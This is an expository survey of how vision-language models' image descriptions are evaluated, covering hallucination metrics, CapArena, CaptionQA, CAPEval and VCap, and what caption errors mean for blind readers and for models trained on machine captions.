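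REVERSE, a method from 2025, shows a similar trade-off. It fine-tunes a model to go back and rewrite a passage when it detects an invented detail. On AMBER with LLaVA-1.5-7B, its mild setting cut the share of descriptions with an invented object from 36.4% to 30.4% and slightly raised coverage, the share of labelled objects named, from 51.0% to 52.2%. The strict setting cut the share of descriptions with an invented object to 10.2%, but coverage fell to 26.9%. CLOSE reached 9.6% with a coverage of 50.3% when it refused a fifth of objects. The comparison is not exact, because Wang and Lai took the figures for REVERSE from published tables instead of running it themselves.

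CLOSE's figures also overstate how well it works, because the same list determines which objects the program checks and which inventions the benchmark counts. When the program refuses a word, the model can instead name an object that isn't on the list. After the program refused "toaster" in one kitchen photograph, Qwen3-VL wrote "coffee maker or blender", and neither was there. In the test with Claude Opus 5.5 as judge, checking only AMBER's list removed every invention on the list but raised the number outside it from 153 to 210. When Wang and Lai extended the checks to about 21,000 nouns, the total number of inventions fell from 312 to 9, but the descriptions also lost 24% of their real objects.

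## 2024 to 2026: detailed descriptions compared with human writing

In CapArena, a 2025 study, judges liked GPT-4o's detailed descriptions of photographs at least as much as descriptions carefully written by people. Most open models of the time did worse. CapArena measured preference rather than errors. In a 2026 test of ten open models, the best one correctly reported only about 59% of the facts that human writers had recorded. Older automatic scores don't work on descriptions this long, and two of them, CIDEr and CLIPScore, tended to rank the better models lower.

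### DOCCI, a human standard of 136 words

COCO's reference captions average 11 words, so they are too short to check whether a whole paragraph is accurate or complete. A model may mention a dozen true details that appear in none of an image's five references. *DOCCI* (Onoe, Rane and colleagues, 2024) therefore provides 14,847 photographs, each with one human-written description, averaging 136 words.

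Jason Baldridge, one of the researchers, and his family took the photographs, mostly in the United States. Baldridge arranged or framed many of them to be difficult, for example a cat on a television screen with a live cat in front of it. Some groups of photographs show nearly the same thing, such as different numbers of green apples on a table.

Writing such a description from scratch tired even expert writers, so the team split the work into three stages. Writers first noted the main objects and their features in short phrases, then combined the phrases into a draft, and finally added colours, textures and the relations between objects. By an automatic count, the average description mentions 17.7 objects, including parts such as a car's tyres. Nearly all the descriptions describe the objects' relative positions, 55% give a count of objects and 23% quote text in the picture.

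To check that the descriptions were specific enough, the team gave people one description and five similar photographs. People picked the right photograph in 97.1% of 1,000 trials. A typical COCO caption, such as "a cat sitting on a table", would fit several photographs in a group like that.

COCO captions and DOCCI descriptions have little in common by the usual metric, CIDEr. When Onoe and colleagues fine-tuned PaLI, a Google VLM, on COCO captions, it wrote 15 words per image and scored 0.0 against the DOCCI descriptions. The same model fine-tuned on DOCCI wrote 122 words per image and scored 16.0.

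Onoe and colleagues also compared the human descriptions with those of GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading VLM, on 100 photographs. Annotators saw no difference in accuracy in 59% of cases and mostly favoured the human text in the rest. They preferred the human text for detail 89% of the time, although GPT-4V's descriptions were longer.

### CapArena's paired comparisons

A year later, *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared descriptions by 14 models with the human-written ones in DOCCI. Five models were closed, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and nine were open, ranging from LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters to Llama 3.2 with 90 billion. Each model received prompts such as "Describe this image in detail."

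The team first had annotators grade single descriptions from 1 to 5. Most descriptions covered the main content, so the annotators struggled to choose a grade and often disagreed. The team then switched to showing them two anonymous descriptions of the same photograph and asking which was better, with ties allowed.

Under the guidelines, annotators looked for accuracy and coverage of the important content, and penalised invented objects heavily. If two descriptions were equally informative, the shorter one should win or tie. The guidelines also suggested that annotators imagine a visually impaired person asking what was in the picture.

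One photograph shows a kitten leaping at a dog's face. The caption generated by Qwen2-VL, an open model from Alibaba, described the kitten as standing on its hind legs and reaching for a stick. The annotators preferred the human-written caption, which described the leap.

Between October 2024 and February 2025 the annotators made 6,522 such judgements, taking 142 seconds on average. To turn them into a ranking, Cheng and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each contestant *A* a strength ξ<sub>A</sub> and assumes that

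$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,\xi_B-\xi_A}}$$

Two contestants of equal strength each win half the time. If *A* is stronger than *B* by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), *A* wins two comparisons out of three. If *B* is stronger than *C* by the same amount, the model predicts that *A* beats *C* four times out of five, even if the two have never been compared directly. The program searches for the strengths that make the actual judgements most probable.

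The platform more often showed the pairs that would most reduce uncertainty in the ranking, and the calculation weighted each judgement to correct for this. The team also repeated the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the judgements to see how much each strength estimate varied.

GPT-4o's descriptions matched or surpassed the human ones. Most open models were well behind, including the largest, Llama 3.2. The exception was InternVL2, which has only 26 billion parameters, but 6 billion of them are in its unusually large image encoder. Scores on other benchmarks predicted this ranking poorly. InternVL2 scored relatively low on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, and POPE's yes-or-no questions about objects did little to distinguish good describers from bad ones.

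### How much the votes prove

To check reliability, different annotators judged the same 400 pairs, and their agreement was 0.782. Cheng and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to differing views of what matters in a picture. Agreement was 0.683 in a second check that counted ties as a separate verdict. Agreement was 0.810 for pairs of models far apart in the ranking but 0.620 for pairs close together, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. The result is therefore more reliable for the gap between GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 than for the order of GPT-4o and the human writers.

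The annotators were graduate students in natural language processing and included the study's first four authors. They knew the task well, but they may also have recognised from the style which descriptions a model had written. Llama 3.2 sometimes used bold headings, while one human description begins with grammatical mistakes, describing a dog "laying on it's belly". The 2021 ratings that favoured human captions may have been affected in the same way.

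Each photograph in the comparison had only one human description, written under DOCCI's rules. These rules produce openings like "A medium three quarters frontal view of a white yacht", which some annotators may have found stilted. The writers also missed details, such as the posters in a building's windows that GPT-4o mentioned in the yacht photograph. All the photographs came from DOCCI and mostly show everyday scenes, so the result doesn't cover artworks or medical images.

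A vote also combines errors, omissions and readability into one judgement. A description with one invented detail can win if the other text omits more, even though voters were told to penalise inventions. This may partly explain why the two studies reached different conclusions about OpenAI's models. Onoe and colleagues asked about accuracy and detail separately and tested GPT-4V, while Cheng and colleagues asked for one overall choice and tested the newer GPT-4o.

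Even the strongest models made mistakes that a person looking at the photograph would probably avoid:

- **Unusual scenes.** A white car was wedged under the back of a pickup truck on a tow truck. GPT-4o wrote that the car's front end was raised, but it was the rear.
- **Small but important details.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet described a grey cat raising its paw. The paw belonged to a second cat.
- **Knowledge of the world.** GPT-4o mini saw five artistic red shields of decreasing size beside a pavement. Together they represented slices of a tomato.
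- **Clocks.** Gemini 1.5 Pro read 1:53 on a clock that showed about 1:07.

Weaker models also miscounted. LLaVA-1.6 described a pile of more than six equally sized concrete blocks as six blocks of different sizes. Most of these errors involve position, number or meaning, so CHAIR would not detect them.

### Old scores on long descriptions

Cheng and colleagues used thousands of human judgements to test the automatic scores on long text. They measured how often each score matched the annotators' verdict on a pair, whether a win or a tie. They also ranked all the models by each score and compared that ranking with the human one using rank correlation (1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse).

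| Score | Same verdict as people | Rank correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.325 | −0.574 |
| CIDEr | 0.384 | −0.279 |
| SPICE | 0.417 | 0.275 |
| FLEUR | 0.458 | 0.393 |
| BLEU, up to four words | 0.474 | 0.424 |
| Polos | 0.479 | 0.420 |
| METEOR | 0.576 | 0.785 |
| Always choose the longer text | 0.585 | 0.710 |
| VDC-Score | 0.557 | 0.890 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.628 | 0.930 |
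| GPT-4o as judge, with the human description | 0.627 | 0.943 |
| A second person | 0.683 | – |

CIDEr depends on phrases that several writers share, but here there is only one reference, over a hundred words long. Two good descriptions can express the same facts in different phrases. METEOR, an older machine translation metric that accepts synonyms and different word endings, did much better.

CLIPScore did worst. It agreed with people on 27% of the pairs with the widest gap in quality, which are the easiest to judge, and on 36% of the closest pairs. CLIP's text encoder reads only the first 77 tokens, as Onoe and colleagues point out, so it never processes the second half of a typical DOCCI description. LongCLIPScore, a version built for longer texts, still had a rank correlation of −0.226, so the cut-off doesn't fully explain the poor results. A single vector for the whole text probably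 can't represent many small facts.

Choosing the longer text agreed with people more often than any of the older scores did. It also agreed more often than VDC-Score, a newer score that turns the human description into questions and answers and has a language model check the caption against them. The annotators were told not to reward length, so the longer descriptions probably contained more of what they were looking for. But a developer who optimised for length would soon get padded descriptions.

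### VLM judges

The last method in the table is a VLM judge. GPT-4o receives the photograph, the two descriptions and nearly the same guidelines as the annotators, and picks a winner or a tie. In the second version it also receives the DOCCI description as a reference. Open models judged almost as well, and LLaVA-OneVision reached a rank correlation of 0.921.

A judge can rank models well while often being wrong about individual pairs of descriptions, provided its mistakes don't consistently favour the same model. METEOR's estimate of how often a model wins was off by 8.2 percentage points on average, and GPT-4o's by 4.4. On the closest pairs, GPT-4o agreed with people 56% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 62% of the time. A VLM judge is therefore better suited to comparing models over hundreds of images than to choosing between two good descriptions. GPT-4o also judged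 its own descriptions, and 14 models are too few to rule out that it favours its own style.

Cheng and colleagues used the judge to build an automatic benchmark, CapArena-Auto. It compares a new model with GPT-4o, CogVLM2 and MiniCPM-V on 600 images, adding a point for each win and subtracting one for each loss. A run costs about $4. On its leaderboard, the average scores are 44.0 for GPT-4o, 13.0 for InternVL2 and −94.0 for LLaVA-1.5. Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters, an open model that was not in the human contest, scored 35.3 and almost tied with GPT-4o in their direct comparisons (−1.0). By this measure, the gap between open and closed models was closing in early 2025.

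### CaptionQA: answering questions from the caption

*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a caption can stand in for its image, as it often must, for instance when a search program has only the text. A model describes an image, and a language model then answers multiple-choice questions about the image from the description alone. The benchmark has 33,027 questions on 657 images, or about 50 per image. The images are everyday photographs, documents, shopping pages and scenes a robot might encounter.

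The questions went through several filters:

1. GPT-5, GPT-4o and o4-mini wrote questions for each of 69 kinds of information, such as colour, position or the labels on a chart.
2. Qwen2.5-72B, a text-only model, tried each question ten times without the image. The program discarded those that it answered correctly more often than chance would allow.
3. The program merged near-duplicates.
4. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the remaining questions with the image. If both gave the expected answer, the question went into the benchmark. People repaired or discarded the others.

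In samples of 50 questions from each of the four kinds of image, 95% to 100% were correct after this process. Qwen2.5-72B then serves as the reader in the actual test. For a question with *K* options, the score is

$$s=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer is correct}\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if it is wrong}\\[2pt] \frac{1}{K}+0.05 & \text{if the reader chooses "Cannot answer from the caption"}\end{cases}$$

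With four options, declining to answer earns 0.30 and guessing earns 0.25 on average. An omission therefore lowers the score less than a false statement that leads to a wrong answer. Yes-or-no questions have no option to decline.

Yang and colleagues tried four prompts on 24 models. One asked for a very short caption, one for a detailed description and one for a very long description. The fourth listed the kinds of information to cover. The table shows scores in percent for six of the models.

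| Model | Very short | In detail | Very long | With a list of topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | – | 90.3 | 89.8 | 83.2 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 60.9 | 84.3 | 85.8 | 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.9 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 74.9 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 54.3 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 65.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8 | 79.0 | 81.0 | 80.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 47.1 | 66.0 | 68.8 | 62.9 |

The very short captions averaged about 21 words and scored between 47% and 61%, with much of the score coming from points for declining to answer. If the reader answers 30 of 100 four-option questions correctly from a short caption and declines the other 70, the score is 30 + 70 × 0.30, or 51%. For everyday photographs, the reader declined 74% of the questions about spatial relations.

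BLIP-2 was not in the test, but its captions are about half as long as these. Scores for short captions differ much less between models than scores for long ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro (54.5%) did no better than several open models. In one-sentence captions, length seems to limit the information more than the model's ability does.

Asking for detail raised the average length to 317 words and the average score by 34 points. Asking for a very long text raised the length to 471 words but added less than half a point. The list of topics made results worse in 23 of the 25 main categories. In one example, GPT-5 filled in the list like a form, with little information under each heading.

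### What a description loses

Yang and colleagues also had models answer the questions from the images themselves. GPT-5 got close to 98% right, but accuracy was about 9 points lower when the reader had only GPT-5's description. The loss was smallest for shopping pages (5 points) and largest for robot scenes (14 points), and it was 11 points for everyday photographs. Among the seven models compared, the average loss ranged from about 9 points to 32 points, with LLaVA-OneVision-7B losing the most.

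Models with similar scores when answering from images can produce descriptions that differ widely in usefulness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B were 1.1 points apart when they answered from the image, but 17.2 points apart when the reader answered from their descriptions. For GPT-5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the gap was about 9 points from the image and 32.3 points from the descriptions. Recognising a detail when asked about it is evidently easier than including it in a description unprompted.

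The loss for GPT-5 reflects more than what its descriptions omit. Qwen2.5-72B, which reads the descriptions, was slightly less accurate than GPT-5 as a reader. GPT-5 also helped write and select the questions, which must have raised its score on the images, and Gemini 2.5 Pro helped select them. Another model might lose more or less on questions that neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 2.5 Pro had helped choose.

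*A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions* (2026) includes older captioners in a similar test of how well a caption can replace its image in several tasks. Google's Show and Tell averaged 20.8 and BLIP 28.6, compared with 38.8 for LLaVA-1.6 with 7 billion parameters and 43.7 for Qwen3-VL with 32 billion. Even the best descriptions scored 20.0 points below the original image for reading text and 13.3 below for locating objects, but only 4.7 below for general questions. The scores were not checked directly against human ratings of the captions.

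### Charts

People have also preferred machine text to human text for charts. *ChartCap* (Lim, Ahn and Kim, 2025) presents 565,000 real charts with captions that average 231 words in a sample. Human-written chart captions often depend on the surrounding article, so they mention things that aren't in the chart and leave out visible information. The team defined what a caption should contain for each of nine chart types, such as the trend for a line chart. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted this information from each chart, and GPT-4o mini put it into sentences.

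Checking a caption against a chart is slow, so the team had Claude write a program that redraws the chart from the caption, and people compared the two pictures at a glance. This was about 24 times faster than checking directly, and the results agreed well (an F1 score of 95%). The Visual Consistency Score automates the comparison by measuring the similarity between the original and redrawn charts.

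Lim and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5-vision, a 4-billion-parameter Microsoft model, on these captions. They then took 100 charts from VisText, an older dataset with human-written captions, and had three crowd workers choose the better caption for each. The workers preferred the fine-tuned model's captions to the human ones by a wide margin on information, accuracy and lack of invented content. They also preferred them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

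The model's captions also have a higher Visual Consistency Score than the human captions, 0.944 compared with 0.917, partly because they include more detail. In one example, the human writer noted only that values rise, and the chart redrawn from that caption shows a simple upward trend. The model's caption includes enough of the data to reproduce the original shape.

The VisText charts are computer-generated, and the human writers were not trying to make their charts reproducible. The result shows that a small model with suitable training can describe a simple chart more fully than those writers did. It is weaker evidence of accuracy, because crowd workers may not check every number in a long caption, and they had proved unreliable for the *ALOHa* test set.

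### Comparisons published in 2026

The most direct comparison of newer models with people uses single-sentence descriptions. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) tested nine models from 2017 to 2025 on 100 COCO photographs and 100 film frames showing complicated social situations. Twenty people described each image, and 50 others voted for the best description. Murlidaran and Eckstein then measured how similar in meaning every other description was to the winner, using the cosine similarity of vectors from a language model.

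On the film frames, descriptions from the four older captioners, including Up-Down and OFA, did worse than the four least popular human descriptions. Those from GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and two generations of Gemini came close to the human descriptions ranked second to fifth. For a frame of a boy getting an injection from a laughing nurse, Up-Down wrote "A young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man", while GPT-4o described the injection and the boy's lively reaction. The newer models did about as well on 100 further images that had never been online, so they had not simply memorised the film scenes.

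The newer models also almost never misidentified or invented things in these sentences. But the prompt told them to leave out objects that didn't help explain the scene, which gave them few chances to invent something. The measure also rewards similarity to one popular sentence, so an equally good interpretation of the scene could score lower.

For long descriptions, *CAPEval* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) had people describe 300 images and then split each description into separate facts. Qwen2.5-72B compares a model's text with these facts and marks each one as correctly described, wrongly described or not mentioned. Coverage is the share of facts the model mentions, rightly or wrongly, and precision is the share of mentioned facts it gets right. Multiplying the two gives roughly the share of all facts that the model reports correctly.

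| Model | Coverage | Precision | Facts reported correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.5% | 86.1% | 59% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 62.0% | 85.4% | 53% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 48.6% | 77.7% | 38% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 45.0% | 73.5% | 33% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 48.3% | 65.2% | 31% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | 43.5% | 45.1% | 20% |

The smallest InternVL3.5 mentions more of the facts than the 4-billion-parameter version but gets more of them wrong, so a single score would not show this difference. The study's closed models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, generally scored high on both measures. The list of facts comes from the human description, so a model gets no credit for a true detail the writer overlooked and no penalty for an invented one unrelated to any listed fact.

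In *VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people counted the errors and omissions in long descriptions. The team used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen3-VL model with 8 billion parameters. The reward compares the model's caption with a reference and checks the image to settle any conflict between them. The team then compared this model, VCap, with four leading models on 500 images.

A judge model listed the facts that appeared in one caption but not another, and the statements that conflicted with the image. Human annotators then confirmed or rejected each item. The last two columns give average scores on CapMAS and DecapBench, two automatic benchmarks that test detailed descriptions of other images.

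| Model | Average words | Confirmed omissions | Confirmed errors | Average human rank of five | CapMAS | DecapBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCap, 8 billion parameters | 1,511 | 4,137 | 494 | 2.27 | 83.5 | 73.7 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro (ByteDance) | 497 | 4,289 | 442 | 2.85 | 79.7 | 67.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 446 | 6,964 | 576 | 2.81 | 79.9 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 351 | 9,749 | 593 | 3.47 | 78.4 | 67.2 |
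| GPT-5.4 | 372 | 7,997 | 996 | 3.58 | 81.4 | 73.2 |

GPT-5.4 had about two confirmed errors per image and the others about one. These counts are incomplete because the method finds an error only where two captions disagree. Omissions outnumbered errors by at least eight to one for every model, though a fact missing from one caption may be counted several times if the other four all mention it. VCap had the fewest omissions, but its captions were about three times as long as those of the next longest model and would each take several minutes to read.

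The comparison included no human descriptions, and the annotators worked for the team that built VCap. Even so, their rankings of the other four models differ from those of the automatic benchmarks. GPT-5.4 leads those four on both benchmarks, but the annotators ranked it last. It had the highest precision of the four on DecapBench, 86.3, yet people confirmed more errors in its descriptions than in any other model's. VCap's reward matched the annotators' judgments on 61.1% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

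## 2017 to 2026: captions for blind readers and as training data

A blind reader can't compare a caption with the picture, and a model trained on captioned images normally treats every caption as correct. In a 2025 survey, a fifth of the blind and low-vision people who used AI image descriptions reported a mistake that had harmed them. Fine-tuning BLIP-2 on COCO raised its CIDEr score by almost half but made its captions less useful for training another model to recognise objects.

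### Blind Twitter users and wrong captions

Researchers have usually had sighted people rate captions with the picture in view. MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues studied blind people reading captions in tweets for *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2016), a paper for a conference in May 2017. They first watched six blind Twitter users go through 14 tweets, each with a picture and a caption from Microsoft's captioning service. Six captions were mostly accurate, four left out something important and four were completely wrong. The participants knew that a computer had written the captions and that some would be wrong. Many captions began with a disclaimer such as "I'm not really sure but I think it's".

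The participants still believed many of the wrong captions. One tweet by Hillary Clinton urged readers to prove wrong those who say "our best days are behind us". The photograph showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant made the caption fit the tweet by deciding that the man must be older. She said she would probably have retweeted it as a picture of a skateboarder, although she had said that she normally has her daughter check a photograph before she retweets it. Another tweet asked why Italy isn't kinder to gay people, and its caption wrongly described a person holding a tennis racquet. A participant guessed that the player might be gay.

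Participants said they judged a caption by whether it matched the tweet. These examples show that this check is weak, because a reader can usually invent a story that connects the two.

MacLeod and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired people, who rated ten captioned tweets. Each participant received one of four wordings of the service's confidence:

| | In words | In numbers |
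|---|---|---|
| Stressing that the caption is right | "I'm really confident that's a cat" | "There's an 80% chance that's a cat" |
| Stressing that it may be wrong | "There's a small chance I could be wrong, but I think that's a cat" | "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's a cat" |

The choice between words and numbers made no significant difference, but stressing the chance of error helped. For captions that didn't fit the tweet, all of which were at least partly wrong, it lowered trust from 2.0 to 1.8 on a three-point scale and ratings of how much the caption helped people understand the image from 3.8 to 3.4 out of 5. For captions that did fit, it raised the ratings of helpfulness from 3.8 to 4.0.

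These effects are small, and overall trust in the captions was about the same under all four wordings. A warning can also mislead when the confidence figure behind it is wrong. The service reported a 98% chance that a photograph of an alligator crossing a golf course showed a horse. A reader given the cautious wording would have heard that the chance of error was 2%.

### Use and harm in 2025

VLMs have since replaced captioners of that kind in apps for blind people. Be My Eyes, a Danish company, connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video. In 2023 it added Be My AI, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe images. According to SmarterArticles' *When Help Makes Things Up* (2026), the company announced in March 2026 that it had passed one million blind and low-vision users, who can still call a volunteer.

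The American Foundation for the Blind surveyed 1,735 US adults in 2025. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analysed the answers of the 622 who used AI to describe pictures or read text aloud, of whom 290 were blind or had low vision. Half of these 290 used it at least once a day. They used it to read text (93%), describe photographs (78%), describe scenes (78%), and find out details of objects, such as what is in a can (76%). CHAIR doesn't test how well a model reads text, which was their most common use.

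Among the blind and low-vision users, 61 people (21%) said the AI had made a mistake that hurt them, compared with about 9% of sighted users. One person asked for the directions on a tube of skin medication, and the AI told them to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". Another used AI to help fill in tax forms that a screen reader (a program that reads a screen aloud) couldn't handle, and a human check caught errors that would have caused serious filing mistakes.

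The 21% counts people rather than descriptions, so it isn't an error rate. It may also be too low, because people can't report errors they didn't notice. The medication error was obvious because ointments aren't chewed, but a wrong number of daily applications would have sounded plausible.

Disabled users rated the image descriptions "mostly accurate" more often than nondisabled users did (59% against 52%), but they gave automatic subtitles of speech that rating less often (50% against 59%). SmarterArticles quotes the foundation's explanation that disabled people can detect errors in subtitles more easily than in image descriptions. The people who depend most on image descriptions may therefore overrate them.

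Users also described benefits. In 2024, Rudaiba Adnin and Maitraye Das interviewed 19 blind people, who valued Be My AI's descriptions as more thorough than those sighted helpers usually gave, according to SmarterArticles. Privacy can be another benefit. In the foundation's survey, 60% of users would rather have an AI tool than a person read them sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled users preferred the AI if the images went to a technology company.

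### Long answers to short questions

*Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 11 blind people used Be My AI. Each participant tried five tasks in a laboratory at the University of Maryland and then used the app at home for ten days. This produced 418 interactions, most with several turns.

In a typical interaction at home, the participant entered 10 words and Be My AI returned 160. The app describes the first photograph before the user can ask anything, and six of the 11 participants considered this a critical limitation. One was looking for her keys in an unfamiliar room and had to listen to "a bunch of information that I did not want". After the first description, participants often asked about a detail it had missed, such as the colour of the pillows on a couch. In 20% of the interactions at home they asked the app to read particular text, and in 10% they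 asked where something was.

A longer first description wouldn't solve this, because in the CaptionQA tests, answers based on even GPT-5's detailed descriptions were worse than answers based on the images. Answering a question from the photograph is more reliable than relying on a general description to include the answer, and it takes less of the listener's time.

Most of the interactions met the participant's goal. Many failures occurred because the information wasn't in the photograph or was unreadable, often on packaging. Sending more photographs resolved 66% of these cases. The app also gave no estimates of size or distance, for example when a participant asked how deep the snow was.

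Some answers were wrong. The app gave "February 2024" as the expiry date on a bag of salad, and the participant realised that it couldn't be that old. A few participants accepted wrong readings of microwave control panels and washing machine knobs, which they couldn't easily check. The study had only eleven participants, and 93% of the interactions took place during leisure activities, so it provides little evidence about errors in urgent situations.

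### Photographs taken by blind people

The photographs in COCO come from Flickr, where people mostly post pictures they have looked at and chosen to share. Blind people can't check whether a label is in the frame, in focus or the right way up. VizWiz, the main dataset of their photographs, began as a phone app in 2010. Users took a picture and asked a question about it, and sighted people online answered. In the connector tests of 2024, one model answered three quarters of VQAv2 questions correctly but only half of those in VizWiz. The questions also differ, so the photographs don't explain the whole gap.

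Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues compared their participants' questions with those in VizWiz, where 44% of questions ask what something is, against 9% in the Be My AI diaries. They suggest that the app's automatic first description had already answered most such questions. The share of questions that the photograph couldn't answer was only slightly lower in the diaries, at 5.5% against 7% in VizWiz. A further 10% of the diary interactions were unanswerable at first but became answerable when the participant sent another photograph.

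A person who can't see the scene may also ask about something that isn't there. *VIABench* (2026), a test built from videos that blind people recorded, found that such questions can lead a model to describe things that contradict the video. InternVL3.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, two of the strongest open models in the test, still made severe errors of this kind, while closed models generally did much better. POPE deliberately includes questions about absent objects, but a blind user may ask such questions every day, for example about the price of a tin whose label faces away from the camera.

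In *VisAssist*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on videos that visually impaired people had filmed from their own point of view. The models couldn't tell whether information was missing from the scene or only hidden by poor filming, and Gao and colleagues warn that this leads to dangerous hallucinations. The difference determines what the user should do next, such as turning a package over if the expiry date is on the other side or holding the phone still if the picture is blurred.

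In the foundation's survey, blind and low-vision participants most often suggested making the tools easier to use without sight, particularly for taking pictures. One totally blind participant wanted to be told to move the camera left or right, and wanted the phone's light to switch on when the room was too dark.

### Checking a description without sight

The 26 blind people interviewed for *Misfitting With AI* (2024) had developed their own ways of catching errors. They experimented with the tools, used touch and other senses, compared answers from several devices and sometimes asked sighted people. They reported errors with complicated page layouts, various languages and cultural objects. In *Everyday Uncertainty* (2025), 20 blind people who used generative AI tools treated the answers as clues rather than facts, and they were equally critical of help from people.

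Readers interviewed in 2024 and 2025 seem less trusting of captions than those studied in 2017, but the studies don't show that readers have become better at catching errors. Some participants in the 2017 study also described themselves as sceptical and then believed wrong captions. MacLeod and colleagues watched those participants read captions, while the later interviews recorded what people said they do.

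*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) proposes showing users where several descriptions of the same picture differ, so they can judge how reliable the descriptions are. If two descriptions of a label give a dose of 5 mg and a third gives 50 mg, the user knows to check the dose.

Comparing several descriptions of the same image reveals errors only when the errors differ between descriptions. Captioners often invent the same common objects, so several descriptions may all mention a dining table that isn't there. A user could then trust the error more because the descriptions agree.

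### One picture, two descriptions

Even an accurate description can be the wrong one for its reader. Suppose the photograph of the brown puppy on the couch appears on two websites. The text a screen reader speaks in place of an image is called alt text, and each site needs a different one:

| Where the photograph appears | Useful alt text |
|---|---|
| An animal shelter's adoption page | "Brown puppy, about three months old, with a white patch on its chest, asleep on its side." |
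| A furniture shop's product page | "Two-seat couch in grey fabric with wooden legs. A sleeping puppy fills one seat." |

Someone looking for a dog would want to know the puppy's age rather than that the couch has wooden legs, and the reverse is true for someone buying the couch. A captioner that receives only the pixels has no information about which details matter to the reader. BLIP-2's captioning version would produce the same sentence for both readers because its 32 visual tokens depend only on the image.

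Scores based on reference captions don't account for this problem because they use the same references for every purpose. The rules for writing references can also conflict with what a reader needs. COCO's writers had to avoid proper names, so "a woman walks onto a stage" would have been a good COCO caption for the Clinton photograph, even though her name was the most important fact about the picture on Twitter.

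The STM Association's *Alt Text Writing Guide for Scientific and Scholarly Images* (2026), which a group of academic publishers released in November, explains that the same image might need quite different descriptions in an undergraduate textbook and in a journal for practitioners. Its own examples have no surrounding text, which the group lists as a limitation.

One example is a chart of wind power output by continent. The suggested alt text describes output rising from near zero in 2000 to over 2,000 terawatt-hours, the steepest growth after 2010, and the large shares of Asia and Europe. A textbook chapter on the growth of renewable energy might need only the first two facts. A journal article comparing regions would need the third, in more detail. If the article's text already described the chart, a much shorter alt text would be enough.

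The group limits its examples to 400 characters, or about 65 words, and recommends a separate long description when that isn't enough. A typical BLIP-2 caption is about a sixth of the limit, while the detailed descriptions in the CaptionQA tests were nearly five times the limit. Neither length suits most scientific images, although users can prompt a VLM to write less.

The group intends the guide partly as a basis for tools that automatically draft alt text for authors and publishers' contractors. Some evidence suggests that having people edit machine drafts helps. In *Semi-Automatic BVI Human-Centered Image Conversational Descriptions* (2025), blind and visually impaired readers were significantly more satisfied with machine-generated descriptions after experts who were also blind or visually impaired had edited them. Giving the language model these edits as examples also produced promising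 improvements. But the study measured satisfaction, and a reader who can't see the image may be satisfied with a clear description that contains an error.

### BLIP-2's captions as training data

Developers also use machine captions to train other models. As with CapFilt, the aim is to replace web texts that don't describe their images, such as "Image Not Found" or "Italien - Ligurien". Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning*, tested which captioner works best for this. They had each one caption the same 128 million web images, then trained a new CLIP model on each set of captions. They tested how well each CLIP model classified ImageNet photographs zero-shot and matched images with captions from Flickr30K.

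The table compares the original captioners with versions fine-tuned on COCO's human captions. OpenCLIP-CoCa is an open captioner trained on about two billion image-text pairs from the web.

| Captioner | CIDEr on nocaps | Different three-word phrases in a million captions | ImageNet accuracy of the new model | Flickr30K, right match first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, fine-tuned | 113.2 | 2.82 million | 20.7% | 49.8% |
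| BLIP-2 | 80.6 | 2.72 million | 28.1% | 50.7% |
| BLIP-2, fine-tuned | 119.7 | 1.97 million | 22.7% | 54.9% |
| OpenCLIP-CoCa | 0.354 | 4.45 million | 32.1% | 39.5% |
| OpenCLIP-CoCa, fine-tuned | 106.5 | 1.81 million | 25.2% | 54.2% |

The captioner with the lowest CIDEr score produced the best captions for training models to recognise objects. Its score of 0.354 may be missing the usual multiplication by 100, but even 35.4 would be the lowest. For both captioners tested with and without fine-tuning, fine-tuning raised CIDEr by a wide margin but lowered the ImageNet accuracy of models trained on their captions by 5 to 7 points.

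Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made the captions less varied, and the phrase counts for these two captioners support this. CIDEr rewards common wording, and captions full of common wording probably contain fewer of the specific names a model needs to learn for ImageNet's categories. Variety doesn't fully explain the results, however, because BLIP's captions were slightly more varied than the original BLIP-2's but produced the lowest ImageNet accuracy in the table.

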